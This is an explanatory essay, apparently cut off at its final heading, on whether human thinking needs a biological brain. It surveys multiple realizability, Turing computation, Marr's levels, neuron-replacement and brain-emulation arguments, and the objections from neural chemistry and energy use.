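# Is a Brain Necessary for Human Thinking? The Arguments, and the Record of Machines Built to Match Biological Abilities

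## What would it mean for thinking to need a brain?

People use their brains to perceive, remember, reason, converse and control their movements. For most of history, nobody knew of anything that did these things without living nerve tissue. Philosophers of mind have long asked whether that tissue is necessary or whether a device made of another material could do the same things, and engineers have asked too since the first electronic computers of the 1940s. Much of the disagreement starts with the words "thinking", which covers both what a mind does and what it is like to have one, and "need", which can express at least three different claims.

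### Neurons, substrates and functions

The brain's signalling cells are neurons. Each has a cell body, branching dendrites that receive signals from other neurons, and an axon, a fibre that carries signals away. The longest axons reach a metre or more, according to BrainFacts' *The Neuron*. The signal is a spike, a quick rise and fall in the voltage across the cell's membrane that travels along the axon. The axon meets other cells at contact points called synapses, where the spike usually releases a small amount of a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire its own spike. The usual figure for a human brain is 86 billion neurons, but Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the evidence supports only a range of 61 to 99 billion.

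A substrate is the physical material and parts in which a process takes place, such as living neurons or silicon chips. A cognitive function is something a mind does, such as perceiving, remembering, reasoning, using language or guiding movement. Substrate independence is the thesis that a cognitive function does not require one particular kind of material.

What a mind does is distinct from what it feels. Someone who scrapes a knee will limp, clean the wound and perhaps avoid the gravel path next time. An observer can check all of that, but can't check the hurt in the same way. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) gives the scraped knee, the sight of a colour and the taste of chocolate as standard examples of subjective experience. A machine could conceivably perform every function a person does, and people could still disagree about whether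 it felt anything. The question of whether thinking needs a brain concerns the functions, and feeling is relevant only if some function depends on it.

### Three claims behind one word

The claim that thinking needs a brain can mean three things. The impossibility claim is that no device made of another material could ever think, however large it was and however long it ran. The impracticality claim is more modest. It holds that such a device could think, but would be too slow, too large or use too much energy to be practical. The only-example claim is that brains are the only things known so far to think. It describes the record up to some date and makes no prediction. The same claim was true of long addition before the first mechanical calculators were built in the seventeenth century.

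The claims are easy to confuse because the same observation can be used to support any of them. For example, critics of computer models of the brain often object that the models track spikes and leave out most of the surrounding chemistry. Campero and colleagues point out that this objection can be read in several ways. It may mean that the full process is too complex for a digital machine to work through in a reasonable time, or that the chemistry itself is essential. A bigger machine could overcome the objection only on the first reading. Campero and colleagues sort 14 objections to machine consciousness partly by whether they present a serious practical obstacle or a strict impossibility. Their subject is experience, but objections about functions can be divided in the same way.

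Forecasters also distinguish between whether a machine is possible and whether it will be built. In early 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters about computer systems with subjective experience for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). The median estimates were a 90% probability that such systems are possible in principle and a 50% probability that one would exist by 2050. These numbers deserve some caution because the sample probably leaned towards people who already took the idea seriously, and because they concern feeling, which is arguably a harder case than thinking. Still, it is consistent to be nearly certain that such systems are possible and unsure whether one will exist by 2050.

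### Performing, simulating, emulating

A machine can match a human ability in more than one way. The least demanding is to perform the same task by any means. We accept that a pocket calculator adds, even though it does so nothing like a person. A man and a computer can both do arithmetic without either being a good copy of the other. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, remarked that a man who tried to pass himself off as a computer would fail at once because his arithmetic would be slow and inaccurate.

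Copying is a further step, and it comes in two kinds. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation, using definitions that go back to a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, without necessarily reproducing its internal processes. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing the internal causal processes at a chosen level of detail. By these definitions, a calculator is not even a simulation of a schoolchild doing arithmetic, because it doesn't reproduce the child's mistakes.

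Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model, a program that learns statistical patterns in text, trained on one person's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions well enough to convince a friend. If the friend then asks about a childhood holiday that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would contain any trace the holiday left there, and would answer from it or report that there was no such memory. They attribute the difference to an information bottleneck. A diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it, and many different brains could have produced the same pages.

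The two copies might give identical answers on topics the diary covers. Only a question about something outside the diary can reveal a difference between them. A simulation can therefore look as good as an emulation as long as the tests stay close to the material it learned from.

The phrase "at a chosen level of detail" is important in the definition of emulation. A model might represent each neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs and fires, divide it into compartments, or follow the individual molecules. Researchers have to choose a level, and they do not yet agree on how much detail is enough. Zanichelli and colleagues set minimum requirements for a model to count as an emulation and treat its accuracy as a separate measurement, so the term alone does not show how good a model is.

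### Computation and the Turing machine

Many arguments about other substrates rely on the idea of computation, which is roughly the step-by-step transformation of symbols according to fixed rules. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device that makes this idea exact. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite list of internal states. Each rule specifies, for a given state and symbol, which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next.

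Very simple rules are enough for arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a machine that adds two numbers, each written as a row of 1s with one more 1 than the number itself. To add 3 and 4, the machine starts with a tape containing four 1s, a 0, and five 1s. It erases the first 1, moves right to the 0, changes it to a 1, then moves back and erases one more 1 from the left end. This leaves an unbroken row of eight 1s, which represents 7.

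Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can solve any problem that a definite step-by-step procedure can solve. The thesis concerns what a machine can work out, not how. Turing also showed that a digital computer with enough memory, enough speed and a suitable program can mimic any other machine that moves between distinct states. He called such computers universal. His example was Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a computer planned in the nineteenth century but never finished, which was to run on wheels and cards. Since it used no electricity but was equivalent to an electronic computer, Turing concluded that the electrical nature of both computers and nerves was a superficial likeness.

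He also estimated that Babbage's engine would have run about a hundred times slower than the computer then working at Manchester, which was itself slow for its day. The engine is therefore an example of a substrate to which the impracticality claim applies but the impossibility claim does not. The theory allows far less practical cases, because a Turing machine has unlimited tape and time. Some of the functions it can compute would need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe.

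None of this shows that a brain is a computer. The universality result covers machines with distinct states and definite rules, and whether it also covers everything neurons do is a separate dispute.

### Marr's three levels

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr proposed that understanding an information-processing device requires describing it at three levels: the problem it solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. He illustrated these levels with a cash register, but a pocket calculator works as well.

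The problem is to combine prices into a bill, and the solution is addition. Marr asked why it is addition and not, say, multiplication. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are paid for in one pile or two, and returning an item should cancel its price. Together, these conditions single out addition, and they hold whatever the shopkeeper uses to do the sum.

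The procedure requires a way of writing the numbers and a method for adding them. One can use decimal digits, start with the units, and carry when a column passes 9. Marr noted that pocket calculators generally work in decimal, while general-purpose computers reach the same total by converting to binary, calculating, and converting back.

The same procedure can also be carried out by different physical parts. A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure as the calculator's transistors. Marr's more striking example was a noughts-and-crosses machine that never loses, which two engineers built out of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set.

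The levels are not wholly independent. Marr observed that a brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, because biological wiring is easy to add and grows in three dimensions, whereas a conventional computer has roughly as many connections as switching elements. Procedures that do many things at once therefore suit brains, while conventional chips are better suited to working serially, one step after another. He did not think this prevented a computer from doing the brain's tasks, since a programmer can always rewrite a parallel procedure as a serial one. The serial version may take much longer, however, which bears on the impracticality claim.

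Using Marr's scheme, we can ask which level a person means when they name a function. If "adding" means getting the right total, any device that gets it can add. If it means working through decimal columns and carrying, the calculator can add but the binary computer cannot. If it means doing so with neurons, a brain is necessary by definition, and the claim that adding needs a brain is only about how someone uses the word.

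The levels also help answer a familiar objection, popularized by the philosopher John Searle, that a computer model of a hurricane makes nothing wet, so we shouldn't expect a computer model of a mind to think. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) replies that a computer model of a calculator really does add. The model keeps the problem and the procedure, which is where addition belongs, but leaves out the physical parts, which is where wetness belongs. The paper concludes that the objection settles nothing about consciousness, because it assumes an answer to which level consciousness belongs to. The comparison is more useful for cognitive functions such as reasoning, because reasoning produces a conclusion, and a conclusion on a screen is still a conclusion. Walking is a mixed case. A program that models a walk doesn't carry anybody across the room,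 so a walker needs some kind of body, but it does not follow that neurons must control the legs.

### Which evidence bears on which claim

If a device without neurons performs a given function, neurons are not necessary for that function, even if the device is slow, enormous and expensive. Correct results are enough to show this when the function is solving a problem, but when it is following a particular human procedure, one also has to look at how the system goes wrong. Marr reported that his first theory of how people see depth with two eyes failed on this kind of evidence. The theory gave a procedure for the right problem, but experiments on human perception indicated that the brain uses a different one.

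If an emulation faithfully reproduced a function at the level of neurons and synapses, the function could not depend on anything in the tissue that the emulation left out. A failed emulation is much weaker evidence about what the function requires, because the fault may lie in missing measurements or in a poor choice of which details to include. Supporting the impossibility claim requires a positive argument that identifies something living tissue does, shows that the function depends on it, and shows that nothing else can do it.

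Chandaria and colleagues warn that evidence that a function works in several materials is not evidence that it would work in every material. Addition can be done in neurons, silicon and Tinkertoy, which shows that it does not need neurons, but not that a bucket of water could be made to add.

Assessing the impracticality claim requires measurements of operations per second, memory, energy, size, and cost. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that running a model of a mouse brain with simplified neurons would take one to two terabytes of memory. The largest single graphics chip of 2025 was fast enough to run the model but held only 288 gigabytes. Figures like these go out of date as hardware improves, and so does a verdict of "impractical" unless it rests on a physical limit.

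The relevant evidence for the only-example claim is a list of what machines can do. Anyone who makes the claim has to check it separately for each function and give a date. In 1950, when Turing published his paper, the claim was true for conversation but had long been false for arithmetic.

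## Why might the same thinking be possible in another material?

Neurons, silicon and Tinkertoy can all be used to do addition, a simple function with an exact definition. It is less obvious that remembering, planning or recognizing a face could also work in several materials. Philosophers have given four main arguments that they could, based on the variety of animal brains, an imagined operation that replaces neurons with chips, the theory of computation, and the prospect of copying a whole brain.

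### Different brains, same mental states

In the 1950s some philosophers proposed that each kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state, as water is identical to H2O. If hunger were a state of living nerve tissue, a machine without nerve tissue could never be hungry. Hilary Putnam objected in *The Nature of Mental States* (1967) that anyone who says pain is a physical and chemical state of the brain has to find a state that mammals, reptiles and molluscs all enter when they are in pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could enter. The theory makes the same kind of claim about every other mental state, so one counterexample would refute it. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that there is one, and suggested hunger, because a mammal and an octopus can both be hungry but the chemistry behind their hunger may well differ.

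The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* puts the argument in a form close to this:

1. Every kind of mental state can occur in systems with different physical make-up.
2. If a kind of mental state can do this, it is not identical to any one kind of physical state.
3. Therefore no kind of mental state is identical to any one kind of physical state.

Philosophers call Premise 1 multiple realizability. If a hungry mammal and a hungry octopus do not share a brain state, what do they have in common? Putnam's answer was functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects, not by what it is made of. He pointed out that we would not call an animal thirsty unless going without water tended to make it look for a drink and drinking tended to make it stop looking.

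Putnam took the form of his definitions from the Turing machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* gives an example of the kind of rule involved: if the system is in state 13 and receives input 7, it produces output 32 and enters state 3. Putnam replaced the tape with signals from sense organs and signals to muscles, and he allowed the rules to give probabilities instead of certainties. A table of such rules does not specify a material, so a silicon device could satisfy it just as an octopus could.

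Ned Block and Jerry Fodor (1972) compared mental states to mousetraps and valve lifters, which people also classify by function. Fodor (1974) concluded that psychology does not reduce to physics, even if every mental event is a physical event. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his argument, a law of psychology might hold for humans, octopuses and machines alike, but its translation into physics would be a long list of alternative states of brains and circuits. Those states do not form a single category in any physical science.

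Much of the later debate has been about reduction, which is a different question from whether thinking needs a brain. David Lewis (1969), for example, defended the identity theory by applying it to each species separately, so that pain could be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs, just as the winning lottery number can be 61 one week and 03 the next. Temperature is a similar case. In a gas it is the average energy of the molecules' motion, in a solid it is something slightly different, and even a vacuum with no molecules in it can have a temperature. Replies like these may rescue a version of the identity theory, but they depend on one kind of state having several physical forms. Premise 1 is what matters for the question of substrate, and Putnam's animals support only part of it, because they all have neurons.

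### The evidence from octopuses and birds

Octopuses escape from aquarium tanks, unscrew the lids of jars and carry shells to use as shields. Their lineage split from ours long before either had a complex brain. According to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), the structures they think with resemble a mammal's only in that both consist of neurons.

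Birds allow a closer comparison, since they share with mammals a lizard-like ancestor that lived about 320 million years ago. Ravens plan ahead, crows count and use tools, and the neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün told Quanta that a bird with a 10-gram brain does much the same as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one. Yet birds have no neocortex, the six-layered sheet of neurons that forms the outermost part of a mammal's brain and that anatomists long believed was necessary for advanced cognition. Most of the corresponding region in a bird contains clusters of neurons without obvious order, which led anatomists of the early twentieth century to wrongly attribute much of bird behaviour to reflex. *Conscious birds* does describe layers and columns resembling those of the neocortex, but only in the sensory areas of the bird brain.

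Researchers disagreed for decades about whether birds and mammals inherited their thinking circuits from a common ancestor or evolved them separately. In the 1960s Harvey Karten traced the wiring of bird brains and found circuits like those of the neocortex inside clusters of neurons. He concluded that both groups had inherited them. Luis Puelles later compared embryos, found that the bird and mammal structures grow from different parts of the developing brain, and concluded that the circuits had evolved separately.

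Studies published in February 2025 combined the two approaches. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues followed neurons as they formed in chicks, geckos and mice (*Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*). The adult circuits were alike, but the animals built them at different times and in different parts of the brain. Marco Grillo, one of the researchers, compared the result to the wings of birds and bats (Stockholm University, *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms*, 2025). Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues catalogued the cell types (*Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*). Birds share most of their inhibitory neurons, which quieten other cells, with mammals and reptiles, but many of their excitatory neurons, which make other cells more likely to fire, have diverged.

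The evidence therefore better supports the view that the main circuits evolved separately, with some shared inheritance. A third study found that mice, chickens and humans share some stretches of DNA that influence how these regions develop. Specialists still disagree about how to interpret the findings. Quanta Magazine reports that one sides with Puelles, while Güntürkün thinks the findings fit Karten's ideas better.

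All this is good evidence that thinking does not depend on one architecture, meaning one arrangement of cells and connections, but it does not show that thinking could use different chemistry. Species differ less at smaller scales. John Bickle (2003), whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, points out that fruit flies, sea slugs and mice all rely on the same chain of molecules to turn a fragile short-term memory into a lasting one. Even some of the features that birds and mammals evolved separately are partly chemical. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* lists four such features that complex cognition in birds may require, including a dense supply of the signalling chemical dopamine to the areas that combine information.

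The shared chemistry doesn't show that thinking requires it, though, because animals could share it simply through inheritance. Birds and bats both flap their wings with muscle, so comparing them could not have shown whether flight needs muscle. People showed that it doesn't by building an aeroplane. Similarly, the animal evidence can't show whether another device can do the work of a neuron's chemistry.

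### Does the same state really occur in different brains?

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale (1999) argued that multiple realizability looks more common than it is because philosophers describe minds and brains at different levels of detail. Philosophers describe mental states coarsely, so that a human and an octopus both count as hungry because they behave in loosely similar ways. But they describe brains finely, so that any small difference makes two brain states count as different kinds. Bechtel and Mundale argued that when both are described at the same level of detail, mental states and brain states match across species. They also appealed to neuroscience, where researchers learn about human vision by studying monkeys, which would make little sense if the two species saw by unrelated means.

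Lawrence Shapiro (2000) used corkscrews to make a related objection. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one are not two different ways of being a corkscrew, because the metal makes no difference to pulling the cork. Two corkscrews that work by different mechanisms are different ways of being one, but there may be little to say about both except that they remove corks. Shapiro suspected that every supposed case of multiple realizability has one of these two problems.

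The cases often look weaker on inspection. Putnam said that octopuses and mammals evolved virtually identical eyes from different kinds of cells. Mark Couch (2004) answered that the two eyes have different pigments, retinas and ways of focusing, and so respond to different light at different speeds. In another well-known case, experimenters redirected ferrets' optic nerves to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and the ferrets could see. But critics reply, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science recounts, that these ferrets saw much less well than ordinary ones and that their hearing area had grown some of the anatomy of a visual area. On that account, the case doesn't clearly show the same ability in different tissue. Thomas Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), question both whether real cases are as common as philosophers have assumed and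 whether there is good reason to expect more. Polger had already argued in 2004 that if many different systems share a mental state, it may be because they share a physical property.

Defenders have mostly answered Shapiro's corkscrew argument and a similar one by Jaegwon Kim, rather than the point about grain. Kim (1992) compared mental states to jade, which turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. A discovery about one gives no reason to expect the same of the other, so there can be no general science of jade, and Kim thought the same of pain. Fodor (1997) replied that jade is only a name for either of two stones, whereas pains share a role in the creature's life, and laws about that role can hold for all of them. Block (1997) partly agreed with both. In his view, features that come from a particular material do not carry over to other materials, but features that exist because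 selection favoured them can. Carl Gillett (2003) objected that Shapiro had assumed, without defending it, that a mental property and its physical basis must belong to the same object, when the basis could be properties of the object's parts.

The point about grain is correct, and it applies to memory much as Marr's levels applied to adding. Humans, bees and computers all retain information and use it later, though humans do so with the help of the hippocampus and bees with structures called mushroom bodies. But a machine might need to copy much of the brain to have human memory, with its particular lapses and distortions.

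But the critics' argument doesn't show that thinking requires living tissue. Though steel and aluminium corkscrews may be a poor example of multiple realizability, they still show that a corkscrew can be made from more than one metal. If silicon could do everything a neuron does that matters for thinking, Shapiro could say that brain and machine realize thought in the same way, and substrate independence would still be true.

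### Swapping neurons one at a time

A second argument does not depend on comparing species. It imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons with artificial devices, one after another. Zenon Pylyshyn discussed such a case in 1980, and David Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, worked it out in detail. As an argument about behaviour, it has these steps:

1. A device made of another material could do one neuron's local job, giving the same outputs as the neuron for the same inputs.
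2. After the swap, the other neurons receive the signals they would have received anyway, so they carry on as before.
3. Surgeons could repeat the swap until no neurons were left.
4. Therefore a brain without neurons could send the muscles the same signals as the original, and the person would act and speak in the same way.

Chalmers's device is a silicon chip with tiny converters that turn incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital form, and turn the chip's results back into electrical and chemical outputs. When the surgeons replace a neighbouring neuron too, the two chips can communicate directly, without converters. The replaced region then uses chemical signals only at its edge, which moves outwards until it reaches the nerves that connect the brain to the body. If other cells turn out to matter, such as the glial cells that surround neurons, the surgeons replace those as well.

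If premise 1 is true, the rest of the argument is hard to reject. When every new part does what the old part did, there is no point at which the behaviour of the whole could start to differ. But premise 1 requires more than reproducing a neuron's spikes. A neuron also strengthens, weakens and grows connections as a person learns, and a chip that didn't do this would seem to work during the operation but fail over the following weeks.

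Chalmers considers the objection that the operation is technically impossible, perhaps because the chips would not fit in the skull. He answers that a lack of room is not an objection in principle. This is right as far as it goes, because a lack of room supports the impracticality claim but not the impossibility claim. He also considers whether a neuron might do something that no chip could calculate. John Searle raised a similar possibility, that the patient would slowly become paralysed as more chips were added. Chalmers replies that such chips would not be doing the neurons' job, and that his principle applies only to systems whose parts do the same job as neurons.

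That reply defends a principle about experience, but it doesn't help show that suitable chips could exist. Andreas Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that Chalmers's principle is compatible with a world in which the laws of nature allow only neurons, glia and similar materials to have the required organization. So the thought experiment shows that if devices can do the job of each neuron, a brain made of them can do the job of a brain. Only work on real neurons and replacements can show whether devices can do the job of each neuron.

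Chalmers also argues that the person would go on having the same experiences. If the final, all-silicon system felt nothing, experience must have either vanished at a single swap or faded gradually over the series. A sudden loss would mean that one neuron in billions could switch a whole field of experience on and off, and Chalmers finds such a jump unlike anything else in nature. To show why gradual fading is also odd, he imagines a half-replaced person called Joe at a basketball game. Joe says that the players' uniforms are bright red and yellow, and he reasons as well as anyone, but he experiences only a tepid pink. He would be wrong about nearly everything he felt, even though he was rational and paying attention. Chalmers thinks it much more likely that Joe's experience would not fade at all.

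Searle suggested a different outcome for the same operation, in which you might go blind and hear your own voice say, outside your control, that you see a red object. Chalmers objects that your horrified new thoughts would have nowhere to occur, because the remaining neurons are doing what they would have done without the operation. He presents his whole argument as plausible, not as a proof, and a reader who doubts that Joe is impossible can reject it. In the version where the voice carries on, though, Searle and Chalmers agree about the behaviour and disagree only about the conscious experience that accompanies it. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990), Searle allowed that a thinking machine made of silicon chips might be possible, and said that nobody yet knew.

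### Calculating what a brain does

The third argument replaces the surgeons with a computer that works out what a brain would do.

1. The processes in a brain follow physical laws.
2. Those laws are computable, meaning that a Turing machine could calculate their consequences to any required accuracy.
3. A digital computer with enough memory and time can carry out any calculation that a Turing machine can.
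4. Therefore a computer could, in principle, reproduce what a brain does to any required accuracy.

Premise 3 is Turing's universality result. Premise 2 applies a much broader claim, the physical Church–Turing thesis, to the brain. This thesis holds that a Turing machine could compute the behaviour of any physical system to any required accuracy. The ordinary Church–Turing thesis is only about procedures. A sufficiently strange law of physics would make the physical thesis false without affecting the ordinary one, so the case for the ordinary thesis cannot be used to support the physical one.

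The phrase "to any required accuracy" is there because the voltage across a cell membrane varies smoothly, while a computer stores numbers with a limited number of digits. Adding digits brings the calculation closer to the real value. Small errors may still grow, as they do in weather forecasts, and the simulated brain could eventually follow a different course from the original. But the original would also have followed a different course if a few molecules had collided differently. It is reasonable to expect the computer to behave as that brain might have behaved, but not to predict the person's next sentence.

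The physical thesis may be false, because the brain may use some process that no computer can calculate. Even if it is true, it sets no limit on the time or memory needed, like Turing's universality result, and it doesn't specify which details of the brain to include. It also doesn't settle whether a system that calculates the brain's outputs understands anything by doing so.

In *The Myth of the Turing Machine* (2002), Chris Eliasmith criticizes a shortcut that philosophers have often taken from Turing's work to functionalism. The argument is roughly that minds are computational systems, and Turing machines completely describe any computational system without mentioning its material, so we can define minds without mentioning their material. Eliasmith objects that "computational system" changes meaning between the premises. A brain is a physical thing that computes, but a Turing machine completely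 describes only the computation, which is an abstract pattern of inputs and outputs. The description omits facts about the physical thing, including how long it takes to compute.

Whether a system has an ability can depend on its speed. Eliasmith imagines two machines that compute the same function, telling friend from foe. One takes less than a second and the other nearly ten minutes. If the approaching figure is a foe, the slower machine may never give its answer. Likewise, a machine that goes through all the right states for catching a baseball will miss the ball if it goes through them too slowly.

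This is a useful correction, and it means that a description of a cognitive function should often include how quickly the function must be performed. A brain built from water pipes would probably react too slowly and miss the ball. Eliasmith's argument counts against the idea that any material would do, but nothing in it shows that only neurons are fast enough. He even accepts that brains can be described as digital machines.

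Eliasmith also argues that matching a physical object to a Turing machine is too easy. Someone who found two unfamiliar adding machines, one using flowing water and one made of silicon, without the designers' notes, could describe each at the level of electrons, molecules or larger parts. Each description would yield a different table of states. With so many tables available, one could probably also find a match with a third machine built to a randomly chosen design. Putnam had conceded something similar in 1967, when he remarked that everything is a probabilistic automaton under some description. This is a serious problem for the view that two systems share a mind because they share a table. It is less of a problem for the argument from universality, which relies on calculating the results of the physical processes in a particular brain and so doesn't require finding a table that fits.

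### Chalmers's emulation argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned the idea of copying a brain into an argument about the future of artificial intelligence. He asks of an emulation only that it reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. The argument runs:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be artificial intelligence.
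4. Therefore, unless something prevents it, there will be artificial intelligence before long.

Chalmers uses "artificial intelligence" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" to mean within centuries. He says that disasters, a lack of interest, or a deliberate decision to stop might prevent its development.

In the premise that the brain is a machine, "machine" means only something made of parts that behave and interact according to laws. Every other organ appears to be a machine in this sense, but some philosophers have denied that the brain is one. J. R. Lucas (1961) argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems in mathematics, that people are more sophisticated than any machine. A dualist might hold that a non-physical mind intervenes in the brain's workings. Chalmers has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness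 but sees little evidence for such intervention, and he adds that people might be able to emulate even a mind that did intervene. He does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

The premise about emulation combines a claim that emulating a brain is possible in principle with a forecast that it will be done. Chalmers bases the first on the claim that a computer can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as one likes, which again relies on the physical Church–Turing thesis. He bases the forecast on steady progress in understanding and modelling biological systems. The forecast could fail even if the principle held, if brains proved too intricate to measure or too expensive to emulate. Refuting the impossibility claim therefore doesn't require the forecast's dates.

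Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose both denied that any computational machine could emulate human cognition. Dreyfus rejected the idea that the brain follows explicit rules, and Penrose thinks the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that both allow that the brain may be a mechanism of some kind, and if it is, engineers might build a device that uses the same processes. The device would be artificial, though not a computer in the usual sense. Thinking could therefore be possible in another material even if the argument from universality failed.

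The premise that an emulation would be intelligent is open to the objections of Searle and Block, who hold that a system could duplicate human behaviour and still lack understanding or consciousness. Chalmers disagrees with them, but here he avoids the dispute by stipulating that intelligence is a matter of behaviour. This makes the premise nearly true by definition. It also limits the conclusion to what the system would do, though that limit matters little for cognitive functions other than understanding.

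Chalmers also offers an argument that involves no copying. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. He concedes that evolution may have needed enormous luck, or a history too complicated to repeat. More important for the question of substrate, evolution worked only with living tissue. Its success shows that an unintelligent process can produce intelligence, but not that the process would have worked with another material.

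## Do the brain's chemistry and energy use tie thinking to living tissue?

The thought experiment in which surgeons replace neurons with chips assumes that a chip could affect neighbouring cells in every way a neuron does. Several philosophers and neuroscientists doubt that anyone could build such a chip. Brain cells influence each other through chemistry as well as spikes, and a brain runs on very little energy. They think both facts tie what a brain does to its living material.

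### Signals that are not spikes

The philosopher Rosa Cao (2022) argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* that neurons are much harder to replace than the textbook picture suggests. In that picture, a neuron collects signals at its synapses and either fires or doesn't.

One of her examples is nitric oxide, a gas that carries signals in the brain. It passes straight through cell membranes, so it can affect nearby cells whether or not a synapse joins them. The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that a silicon part would therefore have to detect the gas at an unworkable number of places. Neuromodulators such as dopamine and noradrenaline also act over wide areas and change how cells respond to other signals. Glial cells do more than support neurons. Astrocytes, which are star-shaped glial cells, help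 regulate synapses, and Cao cites work showing that in fruit flies they directly control some behaviours, including the startle response.

Some molecules serve both the brain's energy supply and its signalling. ATP, which carries energy inside cells, also passes signals between them. Dopamine influences blood flow in the brain and has a role in the control of thought. Seth also cites a finding by Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels (2023) that some neurons fire spikes to protect themselves from damaging by-products of their own metabolism.

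An engineer can usually replace a part that has one job, but many of the brain's molecules have evolved to do several, and later mechanisms have come to depend on accidental features of earlier ones. A substitute has to do all these jobs at once, and each additional job rules out more materials. Cao gives the example of the brain's greyish pink colour, which has no function. Even so, probably no set of green materials could do everything a brain does, so a working green copy is probably impossible. She argues that a part that did everything a neuron does might have to be very nearly a neuron. This is a claim about function, and she leaves aside whether a perfect copy would be conscious.

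### What a substitute has to copy

Cao limits her doubts to the whole collection of states and processes that make up an ordinary mental life. She is "agnostic, or even optimistic" about very specific abilities tested under restricted conditions, because far fewer of the brain's properties matter for them. She cites computer models of perception as relatively successful examples of a narrow ability in another material. This is a large concession if abilities are considered one at a time. Her argument does not establish how many narrow abilities engineers could reproduce before they had to copy the brain's chemistry.

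Whether the substitute needs the brain's chemicals also depends on where it has to work. A chip surrounded by living cells has to detect and release the chemicals they use. Engineers have made a start with dopamine, one of many such chemicals. NTU's *Nature Electronics Paper* (2022) describes an artificial neuron that detects dopamine with a carbon-based sensor and releases dopamine in response. But a machine with no living cells in it needs neither dopamine nor nitric oxide gas. It could store the concentration of nitric oxide at each point as a number, and update the numbers as the simulated gas spread.

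Seth anticipates this reply and says that there would also be infeasibly many simulated locations. Cao points out that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond already takes an enormous amount of computing. She argues that enough gaps of this size would together make some simulations physically impossible in the time and space available. This is a fair objection to appeals to universal computers that ignore how much time and space they need. It supports the impossibility claim only for abilities that depend on such fine detail, and the models of perception suggest that some abilities don't need it.

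Cao also rejects the argument that problem solving must be possible in many materials because an answer is the same whether someone speaks it or a screen displays it. She says this confuses the output with the process that produces it. A chess program can announce a knight move in a voice or show it in pixels, but neither shows that the program found the move as a person would. She is right about this. As with adding, though, the process matters only if the function in question is finding the move as a person would, rather than just finding a good move.

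### Thagard's argument from energy

The philosopher Paul Thagard (2022), in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, starts from the fact that Turing machines have no power supply. Real brains and computers do need one, and he argues from this in four steps:

1. Any real system that processes information depends on energy.
2. The supply and use of energy depend on physical materials.
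3. So the processing of information depends on physical materials too.
4. So the thesis of substrate independence is false.

Thagard says the argument is not strictly deductive, because "depends on" may not carry over from the first two steps to the third. The argument also has a gap between steps 3 and 4. The first three steps show at most that information processing needs some material, while substrate independence is only the view that it doesn't need one particular kind. A lamp needs an energy source, and every energy source involves some material, but the lamp can run on oil or a battery.

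To close that gap, Thagard needs evidence that other materials could not meet the energy demand, and he offers several cases. Surgeons first implanted the Jarvik mechanical heart in 1982, and decades later artificial hearts still served only as temporary replacements, partly because of their power supply. A neural network made of toilet paper would be too slow, fragile and energy-intensive to be useful. He also cites an estimate by Chris Eliasmith and Terrence Stewart that running an artificial neural network the size of a human brain on 2020 computers would take half a gigawatt, about the output of a nuclear power plant.

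These cases show that some materials wouldn't work and that others would use a great deal of energy. Needing half a gigawatt is a strong reason not to build the network, but nuclear power plants exist, so the figure doesn't show that building it is impossible. Other designs could also use much less. Thagard himself describes neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons and use energy mostly when they fire. IBM's TrueNorth has a million artificial neurons and runs on 70 milliwatts. Scaled up to 86 billion neurons, that comes to about 6 kilowatts, some 80,000 times less than half a gigawatt. This estimate is too low for a real brain's equivalent, since the chip's neurons are far simpler than real ones and the calculation leaves out the wiring between chips, but it shows how much energy use depends on the design.

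Thagard concludes that substrate independence fails in important real-world cases, not that it is always false. He allows that engineers might achieve full artificial intelligence by ignoring how human minds work. His argument supports the impracticality claim for particular machines at particular times.

### Twenty watts compared with what?

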